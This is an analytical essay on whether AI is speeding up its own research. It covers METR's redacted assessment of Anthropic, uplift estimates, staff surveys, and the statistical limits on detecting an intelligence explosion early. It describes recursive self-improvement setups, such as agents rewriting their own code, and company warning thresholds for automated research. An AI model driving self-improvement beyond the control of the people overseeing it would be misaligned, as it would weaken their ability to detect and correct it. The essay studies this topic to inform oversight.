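AI improves so fast that an experiment's results can be out of date by the time they are published. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A trial run in March and published in October would have reported half the success rate that agents had reached by then.

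It therefore seems better to repeat a modest experiment with each new model than to run one very large trial. Even a biased test can show a trend if the bias stays the same. The bias changed in METR's second trial because developers became less willing to work without AI as AI improved. Fixed tasks avoid that problem but eventually become too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) used only five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release to judge the model's effect on AI research.

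### Teams with different amounts of computing power

None of these experiments shows whether extra researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to find out, and that further theory and statistics on existing data will add little. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve AI software. If teams with few chips found nearly as many improvements as teams with many, that would suggest compute is only a mild bottleneck.

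Varying labour as well would be more informative. This would take four groups of teams: one working as usual, one with ten times the labour (which could be AI labour), one with ten times the computing power, and one with ten times both. According to the formula given earlier, ten times the labour alone raises research effort only 1.8-fold if σ, the ease of substitution, is 0.5, but 4.3-fold if σ is 2. The group with ten times both would show how much faster progress gets when effort rises tenfold, which gives λ.

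Such an experiment would need many teams, because research depends heavily on luck. If equally equipped teams typically differ in their progress by a factor of two, researchers would need about 10 teams in each group to tell these two values of σ apart by the usual statistical standards when λ is 1, and more than 60 when λ is 0.4. Most studies of AI research so far have been much smaller.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past software progress came from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, and see which change helps more. If data explains most of the progress, they would consider a software explosion less likely. A reader of their post doubts that such experiments would add much to existing research, and would prefer to study what prevents AI from automating the necessary tasks. Studying those obstacles would help predict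 whether full automation will happen, but not whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

The hardest part is knowing whether a result from small models will hold for large ones. Recent algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones, so researchers who test only small models might reject the ideas that matter most. Ho and Whitfill propose testing the same algorithms at several sizes. If the ranking stayed the same as the models grew, researchers could rely more on small experiments. But a test at the scale of the leading models needs as much computing power as those models do, and few organisations have that much.

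The largest size ratio in the experiment by Chen and colleagues was 4.7, which is helpful but modest. A model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) is 4.5 times as large as one with two billion. A model with a trillion parameters would be more than a hundred times as large as the nine-billion one.

### Can the loop run in miniature?

The most direct experiment would run the whole feedback loop on a small scale, but small models are too weak to do AI research. In most of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a powerful model improved models with a few billion parameters, which could never have done that research themselves.

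One way around this is to improve the software around a model instead of the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues list several such projects, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system keeps the versions that score better on programming tests. This is real recursive self-improvement, but the agents' language model and parts of the search process stay fixed. If progress levels off, it might only be because the agents have got all they can out of that one model.

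Chen and colleagues came closer to the real loop when they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So AI can help train a stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 made the successor better behaved, and nobody tested whether it had also become a better researcher, as it would have to be to improve the next model in turn.

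A proper test would cover several generations of models and have a control group. In the first group, each new model would help build the next, while in the control group the original model would help build every generation. Both would have the same staff and chips. If the first group pulled further ahead with every generation, that would be direct evidence of feedback. Shrinking doubling times would be evidence that the feedback was strong enough to accelerate progress.

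Only a leading AI company could run this experiment, and it would have to pay for two series of models and deliberately hold one back. It would also create a small version of the process people worry about. A cheaper version could compare successive models as assistants on the same set of unsolved research problems, much as METR's pilot did on one task. That would measure how much each generation adds to research, although the assistants' discoveries wouldn't feed into the next model.

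## Has acceleration been observed inside AI companies?

Leading AI companies already use each model to help build the next one, but they have no control group for measuring how much this helps. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, an outside group, investigate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up today probably comes from AI. No one has published stronger evidence that this feedback loop exists, but readers can check little of it because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative.

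### What METR could see

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR worked only from records and interviews, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

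These models matter because a company can use a model for months before releasing it. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Anyone tracking only public releases would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two further conflicts of interest that METR disclosed. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. A more basic limitation is that Anthropic supplied all the data, and two Anthropic researchers helped to collect and analyse them.

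### How much faster?

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. The forum writer dprkay reads METR's chart as showing a recent gain of about 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, as METR's main analysis estimates, the models previously gained about 15 points a year. The table adds estimates reported by Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny.

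| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models. METR also has to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and changing this assumption can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so this is another identification problem. It also results from having no agreed unit of intelligence, since a scale that puts the hardest tasks further apart makes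 recent progress look faster.

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A single jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds an extra 12. The company would gain 27 points that year, 1.8 times the usual amount, and then return to 15. Dprkay suspects that Anthropic's Mythos models brought a jump of this kind, and finds that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep fits METR's chart quite well. The check is informal, because dprkay had an AI redraw the chart and left out some models. Even this fit needs a steeper line as well as a jump, and METR's data on the newest unreleased models make a jump alone less plausible.

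The size of the acceleration depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. METR thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 points a year rather than 15, the recent pace of 29 would be only 1.45 times as fast.

METR's overall estimate of about two therefore depends on judgement and unpublished evidence as well as the AECI. Most METR staff on the project agreed with the estimate, but Chan and Huamani report some internal disagreement in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR says a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

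The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The experiments in the previous section suggest that AI may be improving more slowly at open-ended research. But METR has some evidence that the AECI has at times risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, which Brinsa describes as a subjective estimate. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one other explanation. Its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. After weighing these results against other possible causes, partly using evidence it can't publish, METR concluded that the other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October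 2026.

METR could measure the speed of progress by comparing scores before and after October 2025. Finding out how much AI contributed is harder, because METR would need to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same year without AI, which nobody can observe.

The people inside the company don't agree either. Dprkay counts eleven researchers quoted in METR's report. Two of them mention hiring as a cause of the speed-up, and one of those two calls it the biggest cause. A third researcher's favoured explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff reached no consensus on AI's share.

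Even complete data might not give a single percentage for AI's share of the acceleration. Suppose hiring and other changes alone would have made progress at Anthropic 1.2 times as fast, and AI then multiplied that pace by 1.67, for a total of 2. Removing AI would lower the pace from 2 to 1.2, so AI would account for 80% of the acceleration. But if AI had been the only change, the pace would have risen from 1 to 1.67, which is only 67% of the acceleration. The percentages differ because the causes multiply one another's effects, and neither percentage is more correct.

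Anthropic could get better evidence by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. If the teams with early access made more progress, the new model would be the likely reason. The comparison would still miss any effect on work that all the teams share, such as the main training run, and a few weeks may be too short for better ideas to show up in results.

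### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR could reveal only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

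Growth models depend on r, the returns to research effort, which researchers have had to estimate from public sources. METR has now seen internal figures on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and computing power that could improve the estimate, but nobody else can use them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and publishing them might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This would worsen the risks that worry METR.

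The risk argument for the redactions is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could help bring about an intelligence explosion. The argument is stronger for the causes of the speed-up than for plain growth rates, such as the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Competitors could still use growth rates to infer which kinds of research are productive, but a method would be much more useful to them. The commercial argument may explain the redactions just as well, and outsiders can't tell how much each argument counted.

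The main drawback is that nobody can replicate the analysis without Anthropic's permission. A second opinion would be especially useful because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. METR also says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Partial checks are possible. Anthropic could give another evaluator the same access and ask for an independent conclusion. Thezvi supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the full report. If Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4, outsiders could benchmark them to see whether the scores fit METR's trend. That would test the estimate of the pace, but not of AI's share.

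On 5 November McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". The analysis may reveal more of the data, but it can't be an independent replication. METR's access doesn't guarantee that it can answer every question either. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

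### A threshold of two

The gap between public and private evidence has already affected what Anthropic tells people about risk. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

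In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when reasonable analyses of the AECI range from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that waits for proof that it has crossed such a threshold may not act until long after crossing it. Acting once it can no longer rule out a doubling would be safer, but with error margins this wide, the company would act much earlier and sometimes unnecessarily.

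### What staff surveys measure

Before METR had this level of access, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its employees. In May 2026 METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse answers and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, mostly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

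Small surveys easily miss a minority view. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. If 5% of employees hold an opinion, a random sample of 16 has a 44% chance of including none of them.

METR ran a larger survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful AI makes a person's work overall. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may contribute little to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR worded the question.

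These answers may still be too high. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven survey respondents who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and those who like AI may have been more willing to reply.

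Anthropic's staff now report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff answered by clicking emoji, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence. Such a poll can show that people find each model more helpful than the last, but the number 12 means little by itself.

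### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses the amount of code, rather than people's impressions, to estimate how much more research each person is doing. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Some of his colleagues don't accept his assumptions.

Suppose researchers originally spent half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else. In the simplest model, called Cobb-Douglas, uplift is then:

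U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Here M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that researchers originally spent coding (a different quantity from the β in the growth models). Researchers therefore produce 2.83 times as much value, although they write eight times as much code.

The result hardly depends on σ, which here measures how easily code can replace other kinds of research work.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
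|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, we would expect researchers to spend less time coding once it becomes easy. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding more than 20 times as fast, which would also free up a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, we would expect researchers to spend most of their day on it, and a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about eightfold.

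This argument is ingenious, but it addresses the less important uncertainty. Kwa chose a β of 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked considered reasonable. Uplift would be 1.9 with a β of 0.3 and 4.3 with a β of 0.7. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its researchers spent their time before they had AI.

The lines of code may also be worth less than before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If the extra lines were all padding, Anthropic's eightfold increase would really be about 4.4-fold, and uplift would be between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with the most important code. People may also write code they would never have thought worth writing by hand. A reader of Kwa's note says that AI lets them test more product ideas,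 but they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa's central estimate of uplift, after considering such problems, is about 2.5.

An uplift for researchers speeds up the company by less, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.5 then makes research 1.66 times as fast. This nearly equals the factor of 1.67 obtained above from METR's guesses about the pace and AI's share, but the match is partly luck, since Kwa used data from the second quarter and METR's estimate is for October. If labour had an exponent of a third, the same uplift would make research only 1.36 times as fast.

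Labour's weight also affects how to read the Slack polls. Twelve times the labour would make research 3.9 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, but only 2.3 times as fast if labour's weight is a third. Employees could therefore be twelve times as productive while the company's research goes only about twice as fast, although the polls are too weak to establish the twelvefold gain.

### Counting activity and counting results

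Companies also publish the share of code that AI writes. Alphabet, for example, says that AI generates half of Google's new code. This share can reach 100% without speeding up research if programmers were never the bottleneck, and once it does, it can't show further improvement. Kwa notes that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then more than tripled.

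Anthropic's automation index comes closer to research, because it estimates the share of work that AI leads, which was 26% in August. But if the tasks had to be done one after another, and AI did that 26% instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The index therefore leaves out much of the effect that METR was trying to measure. It should become more informative if AI starts to make important contributions alone. Anthropic's researchers described early "signs of life" of such contributions.

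OpenAI's figures on the use of agents mostly measure an input to research. Dprkay reads one of the company's charts as showing that its researchers at the 90th percentile of use were using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Cost may limit this growth, because even a rich company can't afford many more doublings at that rate unless prices fall.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon predicted.

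This is a good reason not to apply METR's doubling to all of AI research, but it doesn't contradict the doubling. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, and he notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures. A company's progress can also speed up even if its agents fall short of a steep forecast.

Another approach is to count public results. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have increased the rate. Anyone can recheck these records, which is a great advantage over redacted company data. The study also measures outcomes rather than activity, such as tokens used or lines of code written.

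However, a count weights trivial and major results equally unless someone grades them, and it rises when more people start looking. If AI reduced the effort of searching old software for security flaws, researchers might find thousands in a year and then run out of easy ones. The count would show a real acceleration in discoveries, but it would be little evidence of whether the next AI model will arrive sooner. Discoveries in algorithms are the most relevant to the feedback loop, but AI companies have good reason to keep their most valuable ones secret.

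### A faster pace without a runaway

A doubled pace is evidence of feedback but not of a runaway, because even a loop too weak to sustain itself can make progress permanently faster. Suppose chips and staff keep growing steadily and s is the strength of the loop, as defined earlier. If s is below 1, an improvement and the shrinking gains that follow from it add up to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times the original improvement, so progress eventually settles at that multiple of its pace without feedback.

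| Strength of loop, s | Eventual pace, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

If AI multiplied Anthropic's pace by 1.67, the strength of the loop would be about 0.4, well short of the threshold. This is between the estimates of 0.19 and 0.56 that the model by Cunningham and colleagues gives under different assumptions. It is also consistent with Naam's view that today's loop is too weak to run away, but not with his estimate of how far it falls short.

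The calculation assumes that the loop has had time to settle and that its strength is constant, but both assumptions may be false. An improvement can take months to affect the next model, so the full effect of today's AI may not have appeared yet. The loop also gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Even a pace that is growing without limit has to double at some point. METR's estimate therefore doesn't rule out a loop that is already above the threshold.

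METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require the self-improvement loop to keep strengthening quickly, and one doubling is not enough evidence that it will.

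Anthropic's computing power also kept growing during the doubling. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but growth at the usual rate still contributed to progress. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without growth in computing power.

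## How early could an explosion be told from steady growth?

If AI research began to accelerate without limit, the first months would look much like rapid but steady progress. In one model, an observer with perfect records could tell the two apart after about 40% of the expected time to the explosion if progress came in 1% steps, and after about 90% if it came in doublings. Real records are much worse, which is why people spent much of 2026 arguing about whether a few months of faster gains were a new trend.

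### Why the start looks ordinary

If software efficiency follows the standard growth equation with ε = 0.39 and at first doubles every 4.5 months, it becomes infinite after about 17 months. The table compares this curve with an exponential that keeps doubling every 4.5 months.

| Months | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.05 |
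| 6 | 2.52 | 3.15 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 7.35 | 1.84 |
| 12 | 6.35 | 26.4 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 10.1 | 377 | 37 |

The table is based on a known steady pace, but in practice people have to estimate that pace from the same data, which makes an explosion harder to tell from steady growth. Almost any smooth growth curve looks exponential over a short enough period. For example, an exponential that doubles every 3.6 months stays within 7% of the accelerating curve for the first six months, which is more than a third of the time that curve takes to reach infinity.

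Nobody can measure software efficiency to within 7%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale, puts the yearly gain in efficiency between 1-fold (no gain) and 50-fold.

### The best an observer could do

Li and colleagues work out how soon an ideal observer could detect the acceleration. In their model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times, and each one multiplies capability by the same factor, 1 + h. Under steady growth, the average wait for the next improvement never changes. In an explosion, every improvement makes the next one arrive sooner on average. The observer records n waits and then decides, once, which kind of growth this is. The number needed is approximately:

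n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

Here ℓ measures how much each improvement raises the arrival rate, so ℓ = 0.037 means the rate rises by about 3.7% with each improvement. The value of z depends on how much error the observer accepts, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing an explosion.

The formula comes from adding up the evidence from each wait between improvements. After k improvements, the arrival rate has risen by a fraction of roughly kℓ. A single random wait typically differs from its average by about 100%, so one wait is weak evidence of a change of a few percent. The wait after k improvements adds about (kℓ)² to the evidence, and n waits add about n³ℓ²/3 in total. The observer can decide once this total reaches 4z², and solving for n gives the formula.

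For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372. Then 12z² is 32.5, its cube root is 3.19, and ℓ^(−2/3) is 8.98, so n is 28.6. For improvements of 1%, n is 129.2. These are hand calculations from the approximate formula. The table uses the exact numbers, which Li and colleagues computed as 30 and 130. Its last column follows from the growth equation.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time passed | Expected time left | Pace by then, relative to the start |
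|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 3 times |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | about 90 times |

Small steps help the observer because they provide more waits to compare in the same time. With 10% steps, the observer can't be confident until about two thirds of the expected time has passed, compared with two fifths for 1% steps. Nobody knows which step size is closest to real AI research. The size of an improvement is a free parameter in the model, and Li and colleagues say it has no direct counterpart in the data.

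### What real observers lack

The ideal observer sees every improvement and the date it arrived, and knows the original pace and how strong any acceleration would be. Any acceleration also starts exactly when the record does. An observer who lacks any part of this knowledge has a harder time telling an explosion from steady growth.

If the observer doesn't know the original pace, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.59 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. With 10% steps, that would mean about 48 improvements instead of 30, and the expected time left would fall from 5.6 months to about 3.

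Detection is harder when the observer doesn't know the strength of the acceleration, ε. No fixed number of observations is enough to detect every possible explosion, because ε could be so close to zero that the record looks like steady growth. The observer has to decide in advance how small an acceleration is worth detecting. Repeating the test after each improvement also gives more chances for a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate rises above 5%.

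Even counting improvements is difficult. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three the next day after someone found a sign error. Someone tracking AI progress could count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas, and still wouldn't know how many of them would help to build better AI.

The mathematical limit applies to any analysis of the same list of improvements, but real observers may do better because they also have other kinds of evidence. For example, a company can ask its researchers where their ideas came from and how much AI helped.

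### The date stays uncertain

In this model, forecasts of when an explosion will happen get more precise as it approaches, but only in absolute terms. Li and colleagues prove that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks, even if the observer knows all the parameters.

This is because each improvement leaves the process unchanged except that it runs faster. If every improvement doubles capability, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a central 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. When capability doubles every 4.5 months, that gives the range of about 10 to 32 months mentioned earlier. When it doubles every month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months, but the longest time is still 3.3 times the shortest.

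An observer who doesn't know ε can still improve the forecast by learning more about it, but no amount of data can remove the randomness in when the next improvements will arrive.

If a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Li and colleagues' example starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be late. It would be even later if it waited for the statistical test, which leaves less than a year in every row of the table above.

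Li and colleagues warn that their numbers are illustrations and "not forecasts". Their model assumes that improvements are independent and never do harm, that ε stays constant, and that computing power and data never run short. It also leaves out any fixed delay in the feedback, which would keep growth finite on every date. The test compares only steady growth with one kind of acceleration. It isn't designed to detect a temporary spurt, which could shorten the first thirty waits in the same way.

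Evidence of acceleration builds up slowly at first because the acceleration itself starts small. This general lesson seems more reliable than any number in the tables.

### Where does the trend start?

Nobody outside the AI companies has a complete list of improvements, so people look for bends in benchmark trends. The result depends heavily on the starting date they choose. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's measure of task length, compares three estimates. The time horizon doubled every seven months by METR's original estimate, every four months among models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months among models from 2025 alone. Over two years, these rates would multiply it by 11, 64 and 256.

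Starting the data later makes a recent change easier to notice, but it leaves fewer models for estimating the trend. It also tempts people to start at a low point just before a rise, which exaggerates the growth.

Letting a computer choose the breakpoint doesn't prevent false alarms. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubled pace within two or three months when the noise was moderate, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that contained none. If there were a 10% chance that the pace had really doubled, an alarm would be correct only about 23% of the time, even if the method never missed a real doubling. The paper recommends using the method to flag cases for further investigation, not as proof.

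On real data, the method finds a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also suggests a change around then. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of four measures of capability, and checked how well each curve predicted later models' scores. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines predicted best, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

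This is good evidence that progress got faster, but it isn't evidence of an explosion, because a new technique can raise the pace once without making the next rise larger or quicker. Several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The three measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where AI companies can easily check answers during training.

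The same kind of data can suggest a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. When they fitted separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, the midpoint for reasoning fell in June 2026. They concede that the data can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau.

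The paper's single S-curve now looks wrong. It levels off at twice its midpoint height, which is a time horizon of only a few hours. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, at about 14 hours. But the paper's warning about fragile forecasts is still sound, and it applies equally to forecasts that fit accelerating curves.

### Was Mythos a new trend?

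The dispute became more pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared the slope of its capabilities index before and after three possible breakpoints, and found that progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the lowest ratio comes from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5, with growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

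One model can produce such a wide range because a high score steepens the line more when the chosen break is closer to that model's release. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. If every earlier model lay exactly on that trend, a line to Mythos Preview from a model released two months earlier would rise at 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old pace. The ratio would be 2 if the line started five months before Mythos Preview, and 1.4 if it started a year before.

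Benjamin Todd considers several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos Preview might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind. The company might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model, as its roughly fivefold price suggests, and been unable to repeat the increase. AI might have learned general skills that make long tasks easier, or it might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd favours the fluke and the extra computing power. He doubts that faster researchers were the cause, because he thinks AI had sped up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

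Anthropic also denied that AI had caused the change. It interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because the details are secret. Anthropic's point about timing is easier to accept. A model can affect capability scores only through the models it helps build, so a monitor that relies on scores is always at least one generation behind.

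### Tests that run out and scores that change

Mythos Preview was also hard to measure. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for it, which left few to determine its score. Todd estimated its time horizon at around 40 hours by comparing it with other models, but the longest task in METR's test took 30 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, its scores may not show an acceleration because few points are left to gain. If a few very hard tasks remain, the estimate depends on how much harder those tasks are than the rest.

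Whether a model appears to be ahead of the trend can also depend on the success rate used. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the old trend at a 50% success rate but almost exactly on the recent one at 80%. According to one commenter, some METR staff thought that measurement noise had raised recent 50% estimates. METR later corrected its method, which reduced recent estimates by up to a fifth.

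Scores for Mythos Preview on the capabilities index also changed. The model seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's it seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months. However, Epoch AI hadn't published a score. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that the figure for Epoch AI's index was an outsider's conversion of Anthropic's numbers, so the two charts weren't independent measurements. Todd adds that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of an older model, which made its scores slightly too high.

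The next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't settle the question because it was less capable than Mythos Preview and so couldn't show how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. Anthropic found that it was only 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quoted this finding and took it as a sign that Mythos had not sped up research much, but the finding doesn't support that inference.

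Better evidence came in November, when METR's data on newer, unreleased models made a single step less plausible, as thezvi also argues. Getting this evidence took about seven months and access to secret data.

### Thresholds that depend on a trend

Uncertainty about trends affects safety policy because some companies have promised to act when progress accelerates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares their commitments. Anthropic's threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but doesn't specify how large the acceleration must be or give a starting date.

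The choice of baseline period can change the result as much as the acceleration itself does. Infobae reports that METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the progress of leading models sped up 1.95-fold shortly after that period began. If Anthropic's pace rose by the same factor then, METR's ratio of 1.9 would be about 3.7 when measured against the years before 2024.

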